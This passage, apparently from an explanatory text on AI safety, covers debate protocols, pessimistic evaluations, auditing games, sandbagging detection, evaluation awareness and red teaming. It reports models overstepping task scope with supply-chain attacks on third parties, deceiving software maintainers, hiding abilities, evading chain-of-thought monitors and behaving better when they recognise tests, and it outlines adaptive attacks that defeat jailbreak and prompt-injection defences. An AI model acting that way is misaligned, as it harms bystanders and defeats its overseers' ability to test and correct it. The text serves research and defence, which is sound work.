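For example, suppose the prover claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. The prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the critic can't tell which, so it picks a range at random. They repeat this twice, each time dividing the range the critic picked. A real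 case would need many more rounds, but suppose the judge can check a range after three.

The critic has ended up at one of 1,000 small ranges, only one of which contains a factor. In 999 debates out of 1,000, the judge checks a true claim and the prover wins with a false answer. If the number really were prime and the prover gave the same argument, the judge would also check one range and find no factor, so in almost every debate the judge sees the same thing whether the answer is true or false. The judge therefore can't accept true arguments of this kind without also accepting nearly all the false ones. In principle training could still use the difference, because the false answer loses slightly more often, but on average developers would have to run 1,000 debates, or 10 billion with ten rounds, to see the critic catch a single error.

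Barnes and Christiano don't expect prime numbers to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard, and so distrust any argument that depends on the absence of factors. They worry more about ordinary questions, and describe how a debater could defend a wrong answer to one. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The argument almost certainly has a flaw, but even the debater who built it doesn't know where.

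Judges can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often just as long. An expert who knows the answer from experience may have to build an argument for a layperson that looks nothing like the expert's own reasoning. One honest argument from the physics debates already had about 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. To favour the honest side at the end of a branch, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

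They concluded that debate can support an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small compared with the computation used in training, or robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate deals with obfuscation by narrowing the claim to arguments that the prover can write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later tried to keep the efficiency of recursive debate by replacing the critic, which has to find the error, with an estimator, which only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error,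 and if not, it loses. The protocol compares the estimate with human judgement in the last round, and with the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims in earlier rounds.

In a version of the ten-range example where the judge can directly settle the claim about any one range, the estimator predicts that exactly one claim is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a range and claims that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim about that range is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover gains nothing on average by hiding the error, because it can't locate the error either. The protocol also rewards the prover at the start for agreeing with the estimator about the main question. The estimator can run the quick test and give a low probability that the number is prime, so a prover that claims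 it is prime usually misses this reward.

#### Stability

Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator again says that exactly one is false. That would imply that the main claim is certainly false, yet each of the ten probabilities is wrong by only 0.1, so an honest prover can gain very little by pointing to any of them. An honest estimator gave the same ten numbers against the false argument, so the protocol cannot treat the two cases differently.

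The theorem therefore needs a new assumption, stability. Let s be a number such that, if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability sε of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, s is 10. If the conclusion is instead that most studies of a drug show it to be effective, and two thirds of the studies are favourable, at least a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4ε, so s is 4 however many studies there are.

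For a debate with d rounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims and has a stable argument earns on average at least 1/s^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And against any prover, there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than the prover, that keeps the prover's average earnings to

(share of questions answered correctly) / s^(d+1) + η,

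where η is an allowance that can be as small as the developers like if the estimator is large enough. A prover that is right on 80% of questions therefore earns at most about 80% of what it could earn by being honest. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as s^d. For three rounds that is about 1,000 if s is 10, which is no better than searching at random, but only 64 if s is 4.

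An honest prover may lose with an argument that isn't stable, but a prover still doesn't benefit from making a false argument. For safety, rejecting a true argument is better than accepting a false one. But the protocol solves only part of the original problem, because true arguments in which every step matters lose along with the false ones that resemble them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send mathematical subclaims, which often have this structure, to a proof checker and leave the rest to debate.

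They also had to correct the assumption. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because of how they had defined stability. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error, which no experiment with language models could have revealed.

### The first attempt to train it

The theorem establishes that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent, but each step requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on hard questions. The estimator's size can also grow very fast with q, the number of subclaims per round, because the bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

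Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they believe to be the first end-to-end attempt to train models with this protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking the final claims several times and taking a majority vote. In each of up to 100 iterations, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. This gave the estimator more help than it gets in the theory, where human judgement enters only in the last round. Every fifth iteration, they also trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

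Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with noisy estimates and rewards near zero, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 0.5 although it had access to the passage.

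Guan and Hou trace the failure to four assumptions that didn't hold. The estimator's probabilities were unreliable. The subclaims drifted from their parent claims, so the arguments weren't stable. The prover didn't learn to respond to the estimator's mistakes, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They conclude that the cause is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and not merely the models' small scale.

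The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since rewarding the right behaviour didn't produce it, even though it is in theory the best strategy. The claim about scale is weaker. All the models were small by current standards, and a model that can't tell whether a statement about a passage is true, even with the passage in view, might fail only because it lacks ability. Guan and Hou list model size, short debates and the lack of any direct supervision of the subclaims among the likely causes. They also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

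Stronger models can get some benefit from debate without being trained for it. *VeRA* (2026) reports a test in which models debated whether 195 proposed answers to 58 problems were correct. A single GPT-5.2 judge wrongly accepted an average of 24.7 of the 137 incorrect answers, and debate reduced this to 3.0. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. It also rejected an average of 21 of the 58 correct answers. The test supports using debate to check answers, but it does not show whether training on debates would make a model honest.

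### Relaxing one assumption at a time

This history suggests a general procedure. Researchers list the assumptions behind a proof, relax one while keeping the others, and look for the simplest case in which the conclusion then fails. They then either repair the method or narrow the claim to cases where the failure can't happen. Barnes and Christiano dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, and the prime-number argument is about as simple as a failing case can be. The 2024 theorem narrowed the claim. Prover-estimator debate repaired the method, but it requires assuming stability.

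A failure is much easier to interpret when assumptions are relaxed one at a time. In Guan and Hou's experiment four assumptions failed together, and by their account the failures made one another worse, since incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisier, which made the estimator harder to train. For further work, they plan to restore the assumptions in order. Researchers would first use final claims that a program can check with certainty, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. They would then measure whether the prover's subclaims follow from their parent claims, keep only the good ones, train the estimator on those, and hold it fixed while the prover learns. After that, they would train the prover and estimator together, and test for obfuscation last.

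Perhaps the next assumption to relax is that people judge single steps correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a follow-up to the work on prover-estimator debate, still represents human judgement as a function that gives one fixed answer to each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong about some limited set of questions. It is easy to construct a case where their basic protocol fails. Suppose people judge a million kinds of step correctly and one kind wrongly. A dishonest prover writes an argument whose only false step is of that kind. The critic points it out, but the judge mistakenly approves it, and the prover wins. The judge's almost perfect average accuracy doesn't help, because the prover chooses where to put the error.

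### When does a contrived failure matter?

Researchers build failing cases on purpose, so a developer can fairly object that nothing like them may ever occur. Barnes and Christiano accept that this is probably true of their prime number example. The objection is less convincing for the physics debates, where people encountered obfuscation while testing something else, then found a recipe for it that seemed to work on every question they were studying. Training could also make the failure more likely. An obfuscating prover wins in recursive debate, so if it finds the strategy by chance, the reward will reinforce it. A failure is much less concerning if it requires a rare coincidence and earns the model no reward.

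But the evidence from the physics debates is limited. The debaters were people, and language models may know things in a form that makes errors easier to locate. Several independent lines of evidence might also have helped the honest side by making its arguments more stable. Researchers could test whether models have the same problem by giving trained debaters questions with hidden flaws and measuring how often the false side wins, or by training a deliberately flawed model to play the dishonest prover. They need to show that the system's real inputs and incentives could produce the failure, but not that it would be common.

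### What a theorem with imperfect assumptions is worth

Every theorem about debate so far rests on assumptions that are at best approximately true. One could conclude that such theorems are useless for deciding whether to deploy a system, since some assumption will always fail in practice, perhaps one that nobody thought to list. For example, a proof may ignore that real training proceeds in finite steps.

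A theorem about a training method is useful if people have better grounds for believing its assumptions than its conclusion. For example, developers can more easily test whether models predict human judgements accurately than test directly whether a model tells the truth about things nobody can check. A theorem also helps to diagnose failures. If a model trained by debate gives false answers and the proof is correct, at least one assumption must be false, so developers can start by checking the assumptions. Some assumptions are safer to get wrong than others. If the stability assumption fails, prover-estimator debate rejects good answers, but if the judge is mistaken, the debate may reward bad ones. Developers need much stronger evidence for assumptions whose failure could reward bad answers.

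The more uncertain assumptions a theorem needs, the less confidence it can justify in its conclusion. Developers who are 90% sure of each of five assumptions should be only 59% sure that all five hold if the assumptions are independent, and possibly as little as 50% sure if they aren't. If any assumption fails, the conclusion might still be true, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Theorems about debate also concern averages. If all the assumptions of prover-estimator debate hold and training reaches the equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε on questions drawn from the training distribution. Developers can make ε smaller, but the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/ε². Reducing the permitted error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies that bound by 100 million, and the theorem still wouldn't rule out a catastrophic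 error.

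## Evaluating on pessimistic assumptions

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe have to test it, but testing its typical behaviour reveals little about the worst it could do. In a pessimistic evaluation, testers therefore give the model or an attacker every plausible advantage and treat ambiguous results as signs of danger.

The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested both models in situations chosen to bring out one serious violation. Astra committed it more than four times as often as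 Sol. Both findings may be correct, since one is about behaviour overall and the other about a few dangerous situations.

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of testing methods, distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do when pushed to the limit) from its propensities (how it tends to behave by default). Testers can be pessimistic about either. They can also be pessimistic about their own methods, and test them by planting a fault to see whether anyone finds it.

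### Giving the model every advantage

A developer usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that block some of what the training misses. An attacker might get around both. Testers who want to measure the worst case therefore switch off the classifiers and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing and gets better at the task. They also give it good tools, a lot of computing power and many attempts. Researchers call this elicitation. The number of attempts alone can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and an attacker can fail without consequence, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success.

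Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

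A small computing budget can have the same effect. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the models kept getting further as AISI raised the limit on how many tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) they could use, up to 100 million. AISI later showed that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to be improving.

AISI's hardest test of this kind is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports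 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

### What an inability result supports

Sol's failure is an inability result. A developer might use it to argue that if testers with every advantage couldn't get the model to break into such a network, attackers with fewer advantages couldn't either. AISI published a template for such arguments in 2024.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that the argument can work for misuse by people, but only if the testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model. Testers might be better, since they can use versions without safety training and fine-tune the model for the task. But an attacker who steals the model's weights can do the same. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government with far more money and specialists.

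So a result showing that a model can't do something holds only for the amount of effort tested. A developer who relied on Sol's failure would have to say what budget and tools it had, and which attackers could do no better. The claim could also become false if someone invented better tools for the model, even if the model itself didn't change. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI said better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the model could all improve the results.

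Researchers disagree about whether such tests can set an upper limit on what a model can do. Grey and Segerie describe tests of dangerous capabilities as establishing upper bounds, though they also say that no test can prove a capability absent. Barnett and Thiergart say that tests give only lower bounds. For misuse, it seems reasonable to treat thorough elicitation as giving an upper bound on what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model, as long as the assumptions about that attacker remain true. Elicitation gives no such bound on what a model pursuing its own goals could do, because that model might use abilities that testers failed to bring out.

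In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The two Astra models therefore skipped part of the attack, so their success is weaker evidence of capability. If Sol had the same advantage, its failure is slightly stronger evidence of inability. Every advantage that testers add has both effects, so a pessimistic test is better for showing that a model lacks a capability than for showing that it has one.

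### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

In the AISI test of Astra and Sol, Souly and colleagues studied propensity, meaning what the models would do of their own accord if OpenAI's classifiers weren't there to stop them. Each model received a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a stated target, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and what looked like accidental access to the internet. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so nothing the tested models did could affect a real system. The testers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

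They counted how often the model tried to insert malicious code into open-source software unrelated to the exercise, apparently to reach the target. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers.

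In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. When the testers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

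The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios the testers wrote to bring out this behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks third parties in ordinary use. The testers also think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Still, the result shows that Astra's training can't be relied on to prevent such attacks, so a developer who deploys it for this kind of work depends heavily on classifiers, isolation and monitoring. Adding one sentence reduced the rate sharply, which is encouraging, but the sentence still failed in 8% of runs, so it can't be the main safeguard in a high-stakes setting.

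The test was not pessimistic in every way. Many runs ended because the model ran out of turns before it could finish an attack, so the true rates in these scenarios could be higher. Souly and colleagues also built the test around behaviour already seen in real incidents, so a model with a new kind of fault could pass. They accept that they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of misbehaviour.

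### Planting a fault

A team that inspects a model for hidden faults and finds none can't tell whether the model is sound or the inspection was poor. One way to test the inspection is to give the team a model deliberately trained to have a particular fault, without telling them what the fault is. Researchers call this an auditing game.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting errors in how they score. They first trained it on invented documents describing these errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests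 that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores as well as specific tricks.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for the fault. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included looking inside the network, prompting the model in unusual ways and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective. Outside auditors often have no more access than that, so they could miss a similar fault. But with only four teams and one model, the experiment can't show how much the weights, the data and the teams' skill each contributed.

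Later work has used many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as secretly opposing AI regulation, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent tries to find each model's hidden behaviour using different sets of tools. Some tools gave useful evidence by themselves but did little to help the agent. Its success also depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from examples.

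#### Models that hide what they can do

Testers also need to know whether they would notice sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. AISI evaluated ten detection methods in an auditing game published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and the other team couldn't reliably tell which ones did. Tests of behaviour alone failed because a model can closely imitate a weaker one.

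Further training was more successful, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This is a problem for detecting deception, but much less of one for measuring what a model can do, because the evaluator wants the higher score in either case.

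Barnett and Thiergart point out that this remedy is limited because it requires people to supply examples of the task done well. If a model could find a kind of security flaw that no human knows about, nobody could write the demonstration that would bring out that ability.

#### A team whose job is to prove the company wrong

Anthropic set up an Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 to apply the same approach to the company's own plans. The team examines whether the tests that Anthropic's policies require before a release, and the commitments that depend on them, would be good enough if the danger were real. It doesn't run those tests itself. If Anthropic's methods for making models safe are going to fail, the team is supposed to prove it to the company and everyone else early enough for the company to change course. Its first large project was *Sleeper Agents*, which planted hidden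 behaviour in models and tested whether safety training removed it.

If a serious and sceptical team finds nothing very dangerous, the company has some reassurance but no guarantee. The team's founders also expected that if researchers kept adjusting a safety method until it worked on one fault the team had planted in a model, its success on that fault would stop being evidence that it would work on others. They therefore planned to hold back some flawed models for a fair test, preferably ones whose faults had arisen more naturally.

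OpenAI has similarly tested one of its own safeguards, monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors when instructed to, though it saw no sign that they could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If a monitor fails against a model instructed to evade it, a developer has little reason to trust it against a model that tries to evade it without being told to.

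### When the model may recognise the test

Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, its developers can no longer argue that it is too weak to do harm, and have to rely on safeguards or on its good behaviour. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory, and raises the open question of what would make developers comfortable deploying it widely. One concern is that the model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

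Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests quite unlike the training, it secretly broke rules or withheld effort in 0.4% of cases, down from 13%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition reduced the misbehaviour. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would persist in real use. They also reported an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. If training has this effect, a test that was informative early in a model's development may be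 misleading by the end.

AISI has since measured the problem in 2026 models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the supply-chain test on eight models. They did this after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted such an attack on real people during an AISI evaluation in July. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs. Astra did so in 32% and Sol in 7%, close to the September figures. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

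Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, because the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

A model may also be able to recognise more than its written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but a count of spontaneous remarks can't capture everything a model is able to work out.

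#### When recognition makes a model look worse

A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated, conclude that nobody can get hurt, and do things it wouldn't do in reality. The test would then exaggerate the danger. Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. Some of the increase from Sol to Astra could therefore come from Astra being better at noticing a simulation.

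There are reasons to doubt this excuse. Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. Some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation didn't exist. For example, it decided that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it actually had 64.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the excuse more directly with Mythos 5. They took its notes from the July incident, as they stood just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the person it was about to attack was real and unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet the evidence did very little to change its behaviour, whatever it wrote about simulations. When it continued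 the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning contains a claim that the setting is simulated. One reason is that some models produce the same claim in real use. A pessimistic tester would therefore discount good behaviour by a model that recognises an alignment test, but would still count bad behaviour accompanied by a claim that the setting is simulated.

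Under this rule, a model that recognises nearly every test can no longer produce a reassuring result, however safe it is. Testers can respond by making their simulations more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the program that ran their simulations extra tools for details such as file fingerprints, and let it go back and correct a mistake that the tested model had noticed. Even so, Astra's awareness of being tested remained too high for Järviniemi and colleagues to include it in their experiments with the July notes. OpenAI similarly concedes, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures in its own tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

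### False alarms

Pessimistic tests will flag some systems that would have been safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models would be dangerous in use, and a pessimistic test flags 95 of these along with 270 of the 900 safe ones. Then 74% of its warnings are false. If developers delayed a release after every warning, they would lose a lot of useful products, and if most warnings were false, they might start to ignore them.

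Of the 635 models that pass the same test, only 5 (0.8%) are dangerous, compared with 10% before the test. That reduction may well be worth the false alarms where a single failure could be a catastrophe. Developers can also treat a warning as a reason to investigate further instead of a final verdict. For example, adding a sentence about scope to the Astra test showed that much of the misbehaviour, but not all of it, depended on vague instructions.

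### Planted faults and natural ones

Critics of auditing games can object that planted faults differ from the ones that matter. In the 2025 game, the training data contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, so a team with the data could search for those documents. A fault that arose from ordinary rewards would leave no such documents. But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, since researchers often train the model to conceal them.

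Researchers can reduce the problem by planting faults in several ways, as *AuditBench* does, and by keeping some that are more natural in reserve. The objection is also stronger against good results than bad ones, because finding a planted fault shows only that auditors can find faults of that kind. If they miss one, a fault has got past them, and a developer would need a specific reason to think that natural faults are easier to see.

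### Capability in a test and danger in the world

Zero Energy lacked much of what protects a real company. Its machines had automated protection, but it had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off an important Windows defence that didn't work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Anthropic observes more generally that the real effects of AI systems often lag behind what their impressive test scores suggest.

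But Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker. The test could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended bank and understate the danger to a small firm with old software.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards against dangerous requests, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the result as a forecast of what users will do with the model. It also means the case for release now depends on those safeguards, and a test with them switched off can't assess them.

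## Red teams: searching for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour

Developers test a model's safeguards by leaving them switched on and asking a red team to defeat them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In an ordinary test, the testers choose the situations beforehand and measure how often the model fails. A red team can study the model before choosing a situation, and it only needs to find one failure if that failure would be catastrophic.

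### Christiano's 2016 proposal

Christiano proposed red teams in 2016 as a practical substitute for running a learner in every possible environment. The procedure works like this:

1. The developers train a preliminary model and give it to the red team.
2. The red team constructs a scenario that could plausibly occur and in which the model would behave catastrophically. The scenario is hypothetical, so nobody gets hurt.
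3. The red team returns the scenario to the developers, who train the model on it.
4. The red team attacks the new model, and the cycle continues until it can't find any more failures.

The red team doesn't have to find every conceivable failure. Christiano's goal was that if a model is going to fail after deployment, the team will already have made it fail. Waymo's school-bus fault instead appeared in deployment, within weeks of the release. A red team that knew the release had changed the car's predictions could have fed the new predictions to every feature that used them, including the one that keeps a car from blocking a bus.

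A red team has some advantages over deployment in exposing failures, because it is trying to cause them and can repeat a promising scenario thousands of times with small changes. But the system will encounter far more scenarios in deployment, and all of them will be real. If the system has enemies, they will also be looking for ways to make it fail, so the red team has to be better at this than they are.

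### An input that nobody can produce

Christiano's main worry was that a model might recognise an input that no red team can produce. His example used a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. A collision is two different files with the same string. Anyone can check a collision in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good hash function. If the strings are 256 bits long, the obvious method takes about 2^128 attempts, which would take a machine making a billion billion attempts a second about ten trillion years.

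Suppose a model behaves well until it sees a hash collision, and then behaves catastrophically. The red team can't produce a collision, so it will never observe the failure, even if it knows exactly what the trigger is. The model might still encounter one after deployment, for instance if mathematicians discover a weakness in the hash function, as they did with several older ones.

A model that changes its behaviour only after good evidence that testing is over could rely on any signal that is easy to check and hard to fake, such as a year of detailed news from after its training. Nobody expects the signal to be a hash collision in particular, but a mild version of the problem has already come up with hashes. Souly and colleagues' simulator needed an extra tool to produce them as file fingerprints.

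Christiano's remedies restrict what the model sees. Developers could blur its input or replace it with an abstract description, such as "two different files with the same hash". The red team can write that description without having the files. If the description were 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be only about a million possible inputs, and the team could try them all.

This remedy removes detail the model may need. A taxi that sees a blurred street can't read a temporary road sign, and a coding assistant can't repair a program from a summary of it. The remedy also depends on whatever writes the description. If another learned model writes it, that model sees the full input, and someone has to make sure that a collision can't trigger it either.

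Christiano's problem matters much less for misuse. If a well-equipped red team can't produce an input, a criminal probably can't either. Most published red teaming concerns misuse, so it largely avoids the problem, but it also provides little evidence about models that might fail without anyone attacking them.

### How red teams search today

Human experts are still the most effective attackers. They need access to the system, a list of things it must not do and preferably a description of its defences. They produce records of conversations in which the system did one of those things. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, the participants collectively broke the defences every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. That compares hundreds of people with one program,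 so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program. People are also expensive, and they miss failures that they don't think of or don't have the knowledge to find. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English only.

A second model can do the attacking instead. Developers give it a description of the behaviour they are looking for and a program that scores each attempt, and it produces far more attacks than people can. They can prompt the attacking model with known techniques or train it to get higher scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, describes a program trained to beat KataGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train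 KataGo. Success is harder to score in a conversation about chemistry than in Go, which has a definite winner. The attacking model may learn to produce attempts that score well without causing the behaviour, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. It will also miss any failure that the scorer can't detect.

If the red team has the model's weights, it can use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to search for an input that brings the model closer to producing a chosen output. This works very well on images but less well on text, which consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by a tiny amount. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient methods unreliable for text and generally recommend searching over the text directly. Gradient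 search also misses failures that nobody can specify as a target output, such as a long series of actions that each look harmless.

A team with the weights can also examine or alter the model's internal state. It could look for inputs that produce a state associated with deception, or set that state directly without finding an input. In principle this gets around the hash collision, since the team could put the model into the state it would be in after seeing one, but the team would first have to know which state that is. The team would also find some failures that no real input could cause, just as a verifier with loose bounds considers impossible attacks.

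Red teams build simulated environments to test AI agents. They supply mock accounts, files and tools, add a temptation or a message from an attacker, and record everything the agent does. AgentDojo, one of the tests that Nasr and colleagues used, has an agent do office tasks with material in which an attacker has planted instructions. Simulations can reveal failures that develop over many actions, which a list of forbidden questions can't. They miss failures that depend on something the simulation leaves out, and failures that a model avoids because it recognises the simulation.

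### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, tries many approaches, scores how close each came to succeeding, and builds new attempts from the best ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

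Two defences that reworded or rearranged the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. A model trained to resist planted instructions failed against 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also got past four detectors, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence secretly ran the model a second time with a different request and compared the results. It failed against 76% of attacks from an attacker who didn't know about the second run, and 95% from one who knew how the defence worked.

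A defence can score well on a fixed list of attacks just because its designers had similar attacks in mind. Real attackers have no reason to keep using attacks that no longer work, so a near-zero success rate for the listed attacks is very weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones.

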